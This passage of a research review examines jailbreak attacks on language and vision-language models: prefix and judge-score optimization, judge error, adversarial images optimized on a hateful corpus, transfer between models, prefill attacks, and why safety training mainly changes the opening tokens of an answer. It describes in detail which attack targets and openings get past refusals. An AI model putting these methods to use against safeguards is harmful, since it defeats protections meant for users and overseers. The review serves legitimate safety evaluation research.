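Against the model defended with circuit breakers, the better opening succeeded only 14% of the time, and adding the judge score raised this to 48%. We would expect this pattern from deeper safety training, where the opening no longer determines the rest of the answer. But the 14% doesn't show whether the search failed to get the opening or the model failed to continue it. The openings were also chosen for the undefended model, and others might work better on the defended one.

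### How much of the improvement is judge error

All of these rates depend on a judge, and judges can make large errors. Zhu and colleagues found that about 10% of the standard attacks on Gemma 2 had succeeded, while automatic scoring counted nearly 40% as successes. To be that far off, the judge must have counted at least about a third of the failed attacks as successes.

When Zhu and colleagues compared judges with human labels, HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 93.5% of Llama 2's answers but only 76% of Gemma 2's. Gemma 2's failed jailbreaks are hard to score because many are unfaithful answers, which can sound compliant without being harmful and are much harder to recognize than direct refusals.

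Such errors made the new openings look less effective than they were. When the search writes the whole prompt, the judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, recorded a rise from 38% to 82% on Llama 3, while Zhu and colleagues' stricter judge recorded a rise from 14% to 80%. The two judges' scores are close for the stronger attack but differ widely for the weaker one, which produced more answers that judges misclassify. Zhu and colleagues also used their own judge to choose the openings, so the improvement they found with other judges is useful further evidence.

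In the experiments by Geisler and colleagues, judge error could exaggerate the improvement for GCG, because the same classifier guided the search and scored the results. For PGD, one HarmBench judge guided the search and a different one scored the final results, which provides a partial check.

Part of the judge score's improvement over the prefix target was specific to the judge that guided the search. On Gemma 1.1 2B, with answers cut to the same length for both judges, the guiding judge rated 96% of the judge-score attacks as successful and the second judge 70%. For the prefix attacks, the rates were 66% and 58%. The gap between the judges was 26 points with the judge score and 8 with the prefix. On Llama 3, the gaps were 12 and 4 points. But when the second judge scored full-length answers, it still rated more attacks as successful with the judge score than with the prefix on all five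 models.

Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random selection of successful attacks, but some of their examples look doubtful. In one, the user asks how to download pirated files without getting caught, and the answer begins by advising the user to look for legal content and avoid copyrighted material.

A rough correction shows how inaccurate the judge would have to be to explain the GCG result. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked HarmBench's classifier against 596 human-labelled answers and found that 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, a measure called precision. If precision were the same for both targets, the success rates on Llama 3 would fall from 35% to 29% for the prefix and from 73% to 61% for the judge score, which would still succeed about twice as often. For the improvement to disappear, precision would have to drop to 40% on the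 answers from the judge-score search while staying at 83.5% on those from the prefix search.

The Gemma 2 figures above imply a precision of about 25%, so it can fall that low. Low precision is less likely to explain the Llama 3 result, because the model-specific openings worked almost as well on that model and no judge scored the answers during that search. Llama 3 was much easier to attack than results with the standard prefix had suggested.

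Human labels from *A Coin Flip for Safety* give more reason to doubt judge scores in general. The paper followed several attacks as they progressed and found no clear rise in how harmful people rated the answers. But the labels cover only answers that a judge had already flagged, and the number of harmful answers may still have grown during the search. When the study corrected success rates for precision, an attack that makes many slightly altered attempts at each request fell from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison.

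The circuit-breaker figures are the least certain. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges wrongly flagged more answers from circuit-breaker models than from ordinary ones. Geisler and colleagues note that the circuit-breaker model often began to stutter late in its answers. A judge may count an answer that starts harmfully and then breaks down as a success, even if it is of little use.

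### Why a search for the prefix can fail

The results help decide between several explanations for a failed search. One explanation, that the search was too weak, is partly right for Llama 2, where most attempts ended in direct refusals and a longer suffix doubled the success rate. Weak search explains much less on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, where a search that came closer to its target gained very little.

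Faulty software, and not just weak search, can cause a low success rate. Beyer and colleagues found that a formatting error too small to see in the printed text cut GCG's success on Llama 2 by 28%. They also ran several reasonable versions of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B and got success rates from 71% to 85%. Zhu and colleagues report 17% for the same attack and model. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups counted successes, since Beyer and colleagues recorded a success if any prompt found during the search worked, while Zhu and colleagues tested only the final one. The requests and judges also differed. A low success rate from one implementation is therefore hard to interpret, even when the target is good.

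Zhu and colleagues had a judge compare the jailbroken answers with those of a Llama 3.1 8B model modified to stop refusing, and choose the more harmful of each pair. Answers obtained with the standard prefix won only about 10% of the time. Those obtained with the new openings won 30% to 50% of the time, where 50% would mean they were as harmful as the modified model's. The attacked models were the same in both cases, so the poor answers resulted from the standard prefix rather than from the models' inability to answer.

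That leaves deeper training and training against a familiar phrase, which are difficult to tell apart because both produce models that start with "Sure, here is" and then stop. Harmless requests can distinguish them. Beyer and colleagues found that some safety-tuned models give the standard phrase an extremely low probability even when the request is harmless. Since there is nothing to refuse, these models must be avoiding the phrase itself. A search for a prompt that produces the phrase then has to overcome this avoidance as well as any refusal, which makes the model look safer than it is.

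Training the model R2D2 against GCG attacks protected it better against new search methods than against a new target. Beyer and colleagues report that it is fairly resistant to other attacks that aim for the same target phrases. But it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request and relies much less on a fixed phrase.

Llama 3 seems to combine the two. It sometimes stops after it has begun to comply, which a model with purely shallow safety training would rarely do, but this appears to depend on how the answer began. After a less familiar opening, most of its non-refusals were harmful. The circuit-breaker model resisted the less familiar openings much better, which makes it the stronger candidate for deep safety training, although its success rates are uncertain.

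These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but newer models can also resist one kind of attack and fail under another. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with text that imitates a model's own reasoning. In its fast-thinking mode, the model was almost perfectly safe on three sets of requests when this text came at the end of the prompt. When a stronger version came at the start of the model's response, 9.5% to 35.2% of the attacks succeeded. This test resembles prefilling more than an automated search, and it suggests that the start of the response was still a weak point for this model.

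Averages can hide this kind of weakness, so *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both the average success rate over all attempts and the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If ten attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, the average success rate is only 10%, but every request has an attack that works. An evaluator who tried only one of the ten attacks would see the model refuse 90% of the requests.

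## Experiments that use a fixed harmful corpus

Researchers optimize for an affirmative prefix or a high judge score to get a model to answer a particular request, but a harmful corpus target does not include a request. In their 2023 study of images, Qi and colleagues searched only for an input that made 66 hateful sentences likely. The model then also complied with requests unrelated to those sentences, and they took this as a sign that the input had made the model harmful in general. Later experiments support the narrower conclusion that an input can make a model write harmful text without making it do what the user asks.

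### An image optimized for 66 sentences

Of the 66 sentences, 21 attack a gender, 28 a race and 17 humanity as a whole. The main experiments attacked MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. MiniGPT-4 turns an image into 32 vectors, which its language model processes like tokens placed before the user's words. Its language model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, learned to refuse by imitating conversations with ChatGPT.

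Qi and colleagues combined the finished image with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each and read them all. An answer counted as a success only if it contained the requested harmful content. The table gives success rates in percent. The last row is calculated from the others, using the number of requests per category that the percentages imply (13, 9, 15 and 3).

| Type of request | Ordinary image | Optimized image | Optimized text |
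|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| All 40 requests | 40 | 82 | 46 |

The image in the table could take any pixel values. An image that differed only slightly from a photograph of a panda still had an overall success rate of about 67%.

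The last column comes from a search for 32 text tokens with the same corpus as its target. This search took about 12 times as much computing as the image search and left the corpus sentences less likely than the image search did. The resulting text raised the success rate for hateful requests but halved it for requests about violence and crime. Images are easier to optimize because pixels can change by tiny amounts, while a text search has to replace whole tokens. Qi and colleagues caution that better text searches might narrow the gap.

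### Testing the "harmful mode" explanation

Qi and colleagues explain their result by analogy with prompt tuning, which had inspired the search. On this view, the image adapts the model to harmful behaviour in general. The best evidence is that the model also produced more disinformation and gave more help with violence, although the corpus contained neither.

A simpler explanation is that the model's safety training was weak. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 40% of the requests even with an ordinary image, so the attack had little resistance to overcome. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) lists Vicuna as having had no safety training.

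A version of the vision-language model LLaVA built on Llama 2 13B Chat would have been a better test, because Llama 2 had much more thorough safety training. But Qi and colleagues report only how it continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The most effective image raised the share of toxic continuations from 9% to 52% despite the safety training, but this doesn't show whether the model would also have complied with harmful requests.

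The image might also have made hateful language more common without affecting refusal. Some of the results on MiniGPT-4 fit this explanation. On 1,000 further prompts, an automated filter flagged hate in 8.3% of answers, up from 2.4%, and harassment in 15.6%, up from 5.1%, while graphic violence stayed at 0.3%. The increase was thus largest for the kind of text in the corpus. However, such filters can miss harmful instructions in neutral language, and more hateful language can't by itself explain why the model complied with more requests for help with violence. Weak safety training and a shift towards hostile text could together account for most of the results, without a general harmful mode.

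Recent work with text shows that a few harmful examples can affect a model's answers to unrelated questions, but that the effect depends on how the prompt presents them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of harmful advice on finance or extreme sports into a prompt and then asked unrelated, harmless questions. When the prompt presented the advice as documents to consult, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers less than 1% of the time. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the prompt presented the same advice as examples of how an assistant responds.

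Harmful text in the prompt therefore changed Gemini's general behaviour only when the model treated the text as behaviour to continue. Several other models showed no difference between the two conditions. The corpus search is closer to the first condition, since it looks for an input that makes the model itself write the hateful sentences. A harmful mode is a plausible explanation for some models, but Liu and colleagues measured answers to harmless questions, so their results don't show that such a mode overrides refusal.

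### Corpus images compared with prefix images

In *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two targets directly on MiniGPT-4. They optimized one image for the same 66 sentences and another for affirmative prefixes, using 66 requests from AdvBench. They then tested both images on 100 other AdvBench requests and on the 40 requests from the 2023 study, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives success rates in percent, and the figures for all 40 requests are again calculated from the categories.

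| Test requests | No attack | Corpus image | Prefix image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 AdvBench requests | 37 | 64 | 83 |
| All 40 requests from the 2023 study | 46 | 82 | 68 |
| Attacks on identity groups | 30.8 | 81.5 | 66.2 |
| Disinformation | 53.3 | 82.2 | 64.4 |
| Violence and crime | 57.3 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 33.3 | 60.0 | 6.7 |

Each image did better on the test that was more like its own training material, so neither target is better in general. The prefix image's 6.7% is probably one success in 15 answers. Most requests in that category are questions, while the AdvBench requests are instructions. Wang and colleagues use this difference to explain why another of their attacks, which combined the two targets, also did worse there than the corpus image, and it may explain the prefix image's result too.

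The two images also failed in different ways. When a user asked for a message encouraging self-harm, the model given the prefix image began as if it were writing one, then told the reader that there was hope and urged them to seek help. When a user asked for a computer virus, the model given the corpus image wrote a hateful tirade about humans as carriers of a virus instead of malicious software. Wang and colleagues give only one example of each failure and no counts, so we don't know how common either was.

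Even so, the examples show that a model can agree to a request without carrying it out, and can write harmful text without doing what the user asked. With the prefix image, the model agreed and stayed on the subject, but its message was supportive. The corpus image led it to write harmful text, though not what the user had asked for. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model follows the request and produces the harmful content, and neither target measures the two together.

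In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 two images at once and optimized both for affirmative prefixes in the final stage. The model became more likely to repeat its agreement or to stop after agreeing. The researchers think the images overshadowed the user's request, although the model's unfamiliarity with pairs of images may also have contributed. A model that stops after "Sure, here is" may therefore not be refusing.

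If the two targets affect different behaviours, combining them should help. Optimizing one image first for the corpus and then for prefixes raised success on the AdvBench requests from 83% to 89%. Adding an optimized text suffix raised it to 96%, compared with 92% when the suffix was paired with an image optimized only for prefixes. With 100 test requests, gains of four to six points could easily be chance, so the benefit of adding the corpus target is uncertain.

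The prefix image also raised the rate of toxic continuations about as much as the corpus image did. One classifier flagged 72% of continuations with the prefix image and 67% with the corpus image, against 34% with no attack. A second classifier scored the corpus image higher. A rise in toxic text is therefore weak evidence of a harmful mode, as an image optimized only for agreement can also produce it. The prompts in this test invite toxic continuations, so a model that follows its prompt more readily will score as more toxic. The corpus image did have a more specific effect on attacks on identity groups, which appeared in 18% of continuations, compared with 6% for the prefix image.

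### Repeating the attack on a newer model

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the corpus attack on Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model, and the attack failed. Without an attack, the model gave harmful answers to 18.4% of requests in the SafeBench benchmark. With an image optimized for the 66 sentences on the same model, the rate fell to 0.95%. The combined attack, which used both targets and a text suffix, succeeded on 97.8% of requests.

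On AdvBench requests, the success rate was 0.4% both without an attack and with the corpus image, while the combined attack reached 70%. The model could therefore produce harmful answers, but the corpus image didn't elicit them. Perhaps the image made the model write hateful text instead of answering, which the judge would count as a failure. It may also have made the model refuse more often. The success rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that a harmful corpus reliably makes a model comply with any harmful request.

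This result comes from one repetition on one model, so the original finding may still hold for models like MiniGPT-4. The combined attack's success also doesn't show that the corpus helped, because Cui and colleagues didn't test the prefix target and suffix without the corpus.

### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

An attack transfers if it works on models other than the one used to find it. If the corpus image exploited a general feature of safety training, it should also work on other models with similar training. Qi and colleagues reported that their images made all three models more toxic, but their main results include only the best of four images for each pair of models. Their full results show strong transfer mainly from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP, both of which use Vicuna. Of the four MiniGPT-4 images, the best raised the Llama 2 model's rate of toxic continuations from 9.2% to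 17.9%, while another lowered it to 6.5%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested transfer on more than 40 vision-language models. They used three sets of targets, two with full harmful answers and one with only AdvBench's affirmative prefixes. Each search included the request that its target answered, unlike the corpus search. With all three sets, the optimized image always worked on the attacked model but had little or no effect on others. Their main transfer figures are for the affirmative prefixes. Sharing an image encoder or a language model didn't improve transfer, nor did optimizing one image against eight models at once.

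Images transferred only between models that were almost identical. When two models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, an image optimized on one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the model it was optimized on. Images optimized against eight close relatives of a model worked almost as well on that model as a direct attack. But even changing the order in which a model's parts were trained prevented transfer.

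Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. They argue that text is the shared data of these models, whereas an image acts more like a direct change to a model's internal vectors. Suppose two models compute the same outputs but arrange their internal vectors differently, so that a rotation Q converts one arrangement into the other. An attack that adds a vector δ inside the first model changes its output score by w · δ, where w is the vector that the model uses to read off the score. Adding the same δ inside the second model changes the score by

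w · (Qδ)

The two effects are equal only if the models' internal directions align. If those directions differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack of a given size on the first model has an average effect of zero on the second, and its typical effect is 1/√H of the original. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%. A change to the shared input affects both models equally because they compute the same function. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so this example is an illustration rather than a prediction.

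Experiments support the explanation. Gupta and colleagues optimized soft prompts, which are input vectors that need not match any words, and found that they rarely worked on independently developed language models. They did work between differently fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model, whose internal vectors were closely aligned. Text suffixes, however, could transfer between vision-language models in the same suite where image attacks had failed, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

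Cui and colleagues have since shown that images can transfer more widely. An image optimized on Qwen2-VL raised average success on five other open models from 41% to 71% on SafeBench. Some of the improvement on other benchmarks came from text used with the image. On AdvBench, this text alone raised success on LLaVA 1.6 from 21% to 91%, and adding the image raised it only to 93%. But on an older Qwen model, success was 10% with the text alone and rose to 72% when the image was added. The earlier failures were therefore due to the search methods as well as the differences between models.

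### What image attacks can say about refusing text

A successful image attack shows that a model can still produce harmful answers and that its refusals fail for at least some inputs. It doesn't show that text could have the same effect, because the image can give the language model vectors that no sequence of words would produce. If an image attack fails to transfer between two models, that doesn't show that they refuse text in different ways, since text suffixes can transfer where images don't.

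Many image attacks also provide little evidence about text safety training, because adding vision to a model can weaken that training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models were about equally quick to attack whether or not their language model was originally safety-trained. They attribute this partly to developers retraining the language model when they add vision, which can undo its safety training. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving their language models' weights unchanged.

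A blank image can change how often a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white image to harmless and harmful requests and tested 17 models in 22 settings. The image made refusal clearly more common in 10 settings and less common in 7. One LLaVA model refused 62% of harmful requests without the image and 29% with it. If a study compares an optimized image with text alone, the difference could therefore come from adding an image rather than from optimizing it. The 2023 study used an ordinary image for comparison, so its main result on MiniGPT-4 doesn't have this problem.

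Zhang and colleagues also found that an image placed after the request could change whether a model refused. A later image can't alter the vectors at the request's tokens, so it must have affected something closer to the final decision. This fits earlier findings that text models have separate internal signals for harm and refusal. In MiniGPT-4, the image comes before the request, so it could have changed either the model's reading of the request or its decision to refuse.

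Refusal in these models still depends heavily on text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that five of ten models refused more than 90% of openly harmful text requests whatever image came with them. Nine of the ten refused fewer than 26% of harmless requests paired with harmful images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that an internal signal associated with refusal in Qwen3-VL-32B responded more strongly to harmful text than to harmful images.

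Zhang and colleagues reject the view that refusal depends primarily on text, but the two sets of results are compatible, because an image can't increase refusals much when a model already refuses almost every openly harmful request. The effect is clearer on borderline requests. Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90% to 97% on harmful requests, but from 40% to 74% on harmless requests that sounded risky.

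## Comparing safety-trained models with their base models token by token

When a developer has released both a chat model and its base model, researchers can compare the two to measure which parts of the chat model's answers safety training changed. A successful attack alone doesn't show this. Researchers give both models the same request and the same partial answer, then compare the probabilities for the next token. In the first chat models tested this way, the probabilities differ mostly over the first few tokens of an answer, which helps explain why a search for a compliant opening can produce a full harmful answer.

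### Measuring the difference at one position

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position t of an answer it is

KL(t) = Σ p_chat(v) × log [p_chat(v) ÷ p_base(v)], over every token v in the vocabulary

where both probabilities depend on the request and the answer's first t − 1 tokens. KL is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Tokens that the chat model considers likely count the most.

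Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "I", "Sure" and "Here". After a harmful request, the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.90 × log 9 + 0.05 × log 0.1 + 0.05 × log 0.125 = 1.76

Now suppose both models are 50 tokens into a harmful answer. The chat model gives the three possible next words probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the base model gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The divergence is only about 0.006.

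In their 2024 study of shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions, then measured the KL divergence between chat and base models at each token of those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They used another model's answers because a chat model rarely writes harmful ones itself, so its own output wouldn't show what it does in the middle of one.

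A low KL late in the answer suggests, but doesn't prove, that the chat model will continue as the base model would. If the base model had a 0.01% chance of starting to refuse at each token of a harmful answer and the chat model had a 1% chance, the difference would add only about 0.036 to the KL, which would be hard to see on a graph that starts near 2. Yet over 100 tokens, the chat model would have a 63% chance of starting to refuse, compared with 1% for the base model. Researchers therefore also need to test whether the chat model stops.

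### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Qi and colleagues tested how much a refusal opening reduces harmful answers without any safety training. They prefilled the answers of base models with common refusal phrases and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Base model | No prefilled opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
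|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

With the longest of these openings, the base models gave harmful answers about as rarely as the chat models did. Qi and colleagues explain that a base model has learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't do something don't usually then do it. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making refusal phrases likely and relying on what the base model already knows for the rest of the answer.

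The wording of the opening still matters in a base model. After "I apologize", about one answer in seven was harmful, perhaps because an apology can introduce many things besides a refusal. Adding "but I cannot" removed most of that ambiguity.

### Why an affirmative prefix should work

Qi and colleagues tested the reverse case by starting each of a chat model's answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. As they prefilled more tokens, the share of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Changing only the opening caused this increase. Prefilling may also affect how the model represents the request, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) investigates its internal effects in four small models.

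These results predict that an affirmative prefix will be a good proxy target. If the chat and base models give nearly the same probabilities after an opening o, then

P_chat(harmful | x, o) ≈ P_base(harmful | x, o)

Safety training has then left h, the chance of harm after a compliant opening, about as high as in the base model, so a jailbreak search that targets this opening only has to make the model produce it. Qi and colleagues conclude that such searches work by exploiting shallow safety training.

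The approximation holds only if the later differences are very small, because they add up. The KL between two models' whole continuations is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the continuations the chat model would write. A KL of 0.006 per token adds up to 1.8 over 300 tokens, about as much as the difference at the opening in the example above. A chat model could therefore have a much lower h than its base model even if its KL looks flat after the first few tokens. This may partly explain why searches for the standard prefix often got past Gemma 2's refusals without producing harmful answers.

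Fine-tuning that removes safety training also shifts a model's probabilities far more over the first few tokens of its answers than over later ones. Qi and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. Just six training steps raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

### Why safety training changes mainly the opening

The training data is part of the explanation. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning rarely fills this gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening it could learn to recover from. The data used to compare answers may also emphasize the opening. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the signal separating preferred answers from rejected ones is often concentrated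 in the early tokens.

Example refusals can be hundreds of tokens long, and although the model trains on every token, it learns little from the later ones. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because the base model can already predict the rest of a refusal once it has begun.

A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on an example pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If a refusal begins with "I" and the base model gives that token a probability of 0.10, the push is 0.90. If the model gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is only 0.01.

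Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency, meaning that a model tends to continue the kind of text that has already begun. They assume that the base model has this property for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data. For any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the model gives the next token a probability of more than 1 − ε:

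p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε, for every t > t_c

The next step is a bound on how much the probabilities can change. Let Aₜ be the matrix that records how much each probability changes when each score changes slightly, and let ‖Aₜ‖² be the sum of its squared entries. Then

‖Aₜ‖² ≤ 1 − p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ)² < 2ε

When the model is almost certain of the next token, small changes to the scores barely affect the probabilities. The model's weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. If C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores, then the gradient from each late token of a refusal, which determines how that token changes the weights in training, is smaller than

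C√(2ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

This bound approaches zero as ε does. A similar bound holds for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The late tokens of both answers contribute little, because the base model already predicts how each will continue.

The theorem extends this from one training step to many. A small gradient at late positions means that the first step hardly changes the probabilities there. The model therefore remains nearly certain of the late tokens, so the next gradient is small too. If the relevant gradients and rates of change stay bounded and the steps are small enough, then after K steps

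‖p_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₜ) − p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₜ)‖ ≤ δ, for every t > t_c

where δ is any tolerance chosen in advance and the left-hand side is the size of the difference between the two models' lists of probabilities. If the opening is harmful, the chat model should therefore continue much as the base model would.

The theorem explains why late positions stay the same, but it assumes that training changes the opening. It also holds only if the training steps get smaller as their number grows, which limits the total change training can make to the model.

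Its main assumption is stronger than the evidence supports. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models gave to each token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. They note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where an idea can be worded many ways, and claim only a "soft" version of the assumption.

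The effect should be weaker for late tokens with probabilities near 0.5, where the push is about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the unlikely "I" in the example above. But the push falls by less than half, and a long refusal has many more late tokens than early ones, so the total effect of the late tokens could still be large.

The pushes from different examples can also cancel out. Suppose the base model gives "request" and "question" a probability of 0.5 each, and half of the training refusals use each word. The opposing pushes then average to zero, so training would barely change the model's predictions at late positions, even though the model was uncertain of every word. This requires the training refusals to continue with each word as often as the base model predicts. The proportions could plausibly match roughly, but they are unlikely to match exactly because developers' refusals have their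 own style.

### Rival explanations

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute shallow training to gradients concentrated on early tokens, but they explain the concentration differently. They argue that late tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which dilutes their training signal, while early tokens affect all the predictions that follow. They therefore attribute a token's weaker signal to its late position, whereas Lyu and colleagues attribute it to the model already expecting the token.

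The two accounts differ on how strong the training signal should be when a harmful answer suddenly turns into a refusal. Lyu and colleagues' account predicts a strong signal even hundreds of tokens into the answer, because the base model would assign the turn a low probability. Bach and colleagues' account predicts a weaker one. Models do learn from examples of this kind, which suggests that predictability matters more. Bach and colleagues' proposed mechanism is also doubtful for training on fixed examples, because the model's error on each token is computed directly at that token's position.

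The fine-tuning experiment by Qi and colleagues offers some further support for Lyu and colleagues. The chat model assigned the lowest probability to the first few tokens of the harmful examples, and those tokens also produced the largest gradients. But because the least likely tokens were also the earliest, the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a third explanation, which applies to reinforcement learning. The training objective there combines the expected harm of an answer with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young shows that the harm gradient from position t is the average covariance between hₜ and

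∇ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which shows how changing the weights would change the log-probability of token t. If all possible next tokens lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training has no reason to prefer one to another. Young calls the point after which an answer's harmfulness is settled the harm horizon. No token after it contributes to the gradient.

After "I apologize, but I cannot", for example, nearly every continuation is safe, so a different next word would hardly change the reward. A token matters here if it can change the outcome, regardless of how predictable it is. Even a very surprising late token could have no effect on training if the answer were equally harmful without it.

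In practice the horizon is rarely sharp, because models sometimes refuse after a compliant opening or comply after an apparent refusal. Young's result also covers these cases. The gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of how much of the variation in harm that token accounts for, so it can be nonzero at tokens that might still change the outcome.

The accounts also disagree about the remedy. Bach and colleagues regard shallow training as unfinished, so more training on the neglected positions should complete it. Young argues that shallow training is the best solution to the usual objective, so more data or better optimization wouldn't help unless developers also changed what they reward. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the method Bach and colleagues propose also changes the objective by adding a new term.

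### Whether position is the right measure of depth

A curve of KL against position suggests that safety training protects the start of an answer and that its effect fades with distance. This is not the whole explanation, because opening with a long refusal does not always keep the rest of the answer safe. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text could redirect two chat models well after a refusal had begun, and that the models then usually continued the harmful text. The text just before the next token seems to matter more than how the answer opened.

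Their measure of success was loose, though, because they counted any continuation that contained no standard refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens.

A model can also return to refusing after a long harmful passage. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled models with harmful answers and then inserted the template tokens that normally come just before an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful passage of 100 tokens. With the template tokens inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

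The model could therefore still refuse, but ordinary continuation didn't trigger a refusal. Safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after the template tokens, and inserting them again may make the next token look like the start of a new answer. If so, refusal depends on the distance from the latest template tokens, not on the number of tokens since the answer began.

KL can also mislead by staying high where training hasn't made the model safer. A model uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes how its answers begin will also change later text. Young shows that these changes can keep KL above zero beyond the harm horizon even though they are unrelated to harm. Bach and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. KL fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on, which is still a substantial difference at every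 token. Most of the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did were punctuation, formatting and common words.

But some of the remaining difference seems to concern safety. Bach and colleagues amplified it, without retraining the chat model, by lowering the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. The success rate of prefilling four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Amplifying a purely stylistic difference probably wouldn't have stopped so many harmful answers. However, the method took effect just after the four prefilled tokens, where KL is still high, so the result provides little evidence about positions hundreds of tokens later.

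In addition to KL divergence, Young proposes measuring the probability of a refusal at several points in a harmful answer. This would distinguish a model that can stop late in an answer from one that merely writes differently than its base model.

### Newer models and models that reason first

Newer models are not consistently more resistant to prefilling. Bach and colleagues prefilled four chat models with compliant openings that restated the request. The attack succeeded 23% of the time on Llama 2 7B, the standard example of shallow safety training, compared with 86% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and 96% on Qwen 3 8B.

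On Llama 3.1, four prefilled tokens worked about half as often as the full opening. This is consistent with the attack results, in which Llama 3 models often failed to complete a harmful answer after the standard prefix but completed one much more often after other openings. A few compliant words may be too ambiguous to determine the rest of the answer, just as "I apologize" was for the base models.

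Results for the same model can vary greatly between studies. Lyu and colleagues further trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary refusals, then prefilled 25 tokens and recorded a success rate of 75%. This was more than three times Bach and colleagues' figure for the original model, but the two studies used different requests, openings and tests of success.

Other work confirms the weakness is widespread. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) prefilled 5 to 25 tokens on five models and found an average attack success rate of 49.6%. Zhang and colleagues report that prefilling 25 tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, including on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, obtained harmful answers from all 50 open models they tested, and larger models were generally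 no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. Their highest rates count a request as successful if any of the many openings they tried worked.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer harmful passages than most models did, but its refusals also became rare as the passage grew. A model may recover after 10 harmful tokens but not after 100, so depth is better described as a curve of refusal rate against passage length than as a property that a model either has or lacks.

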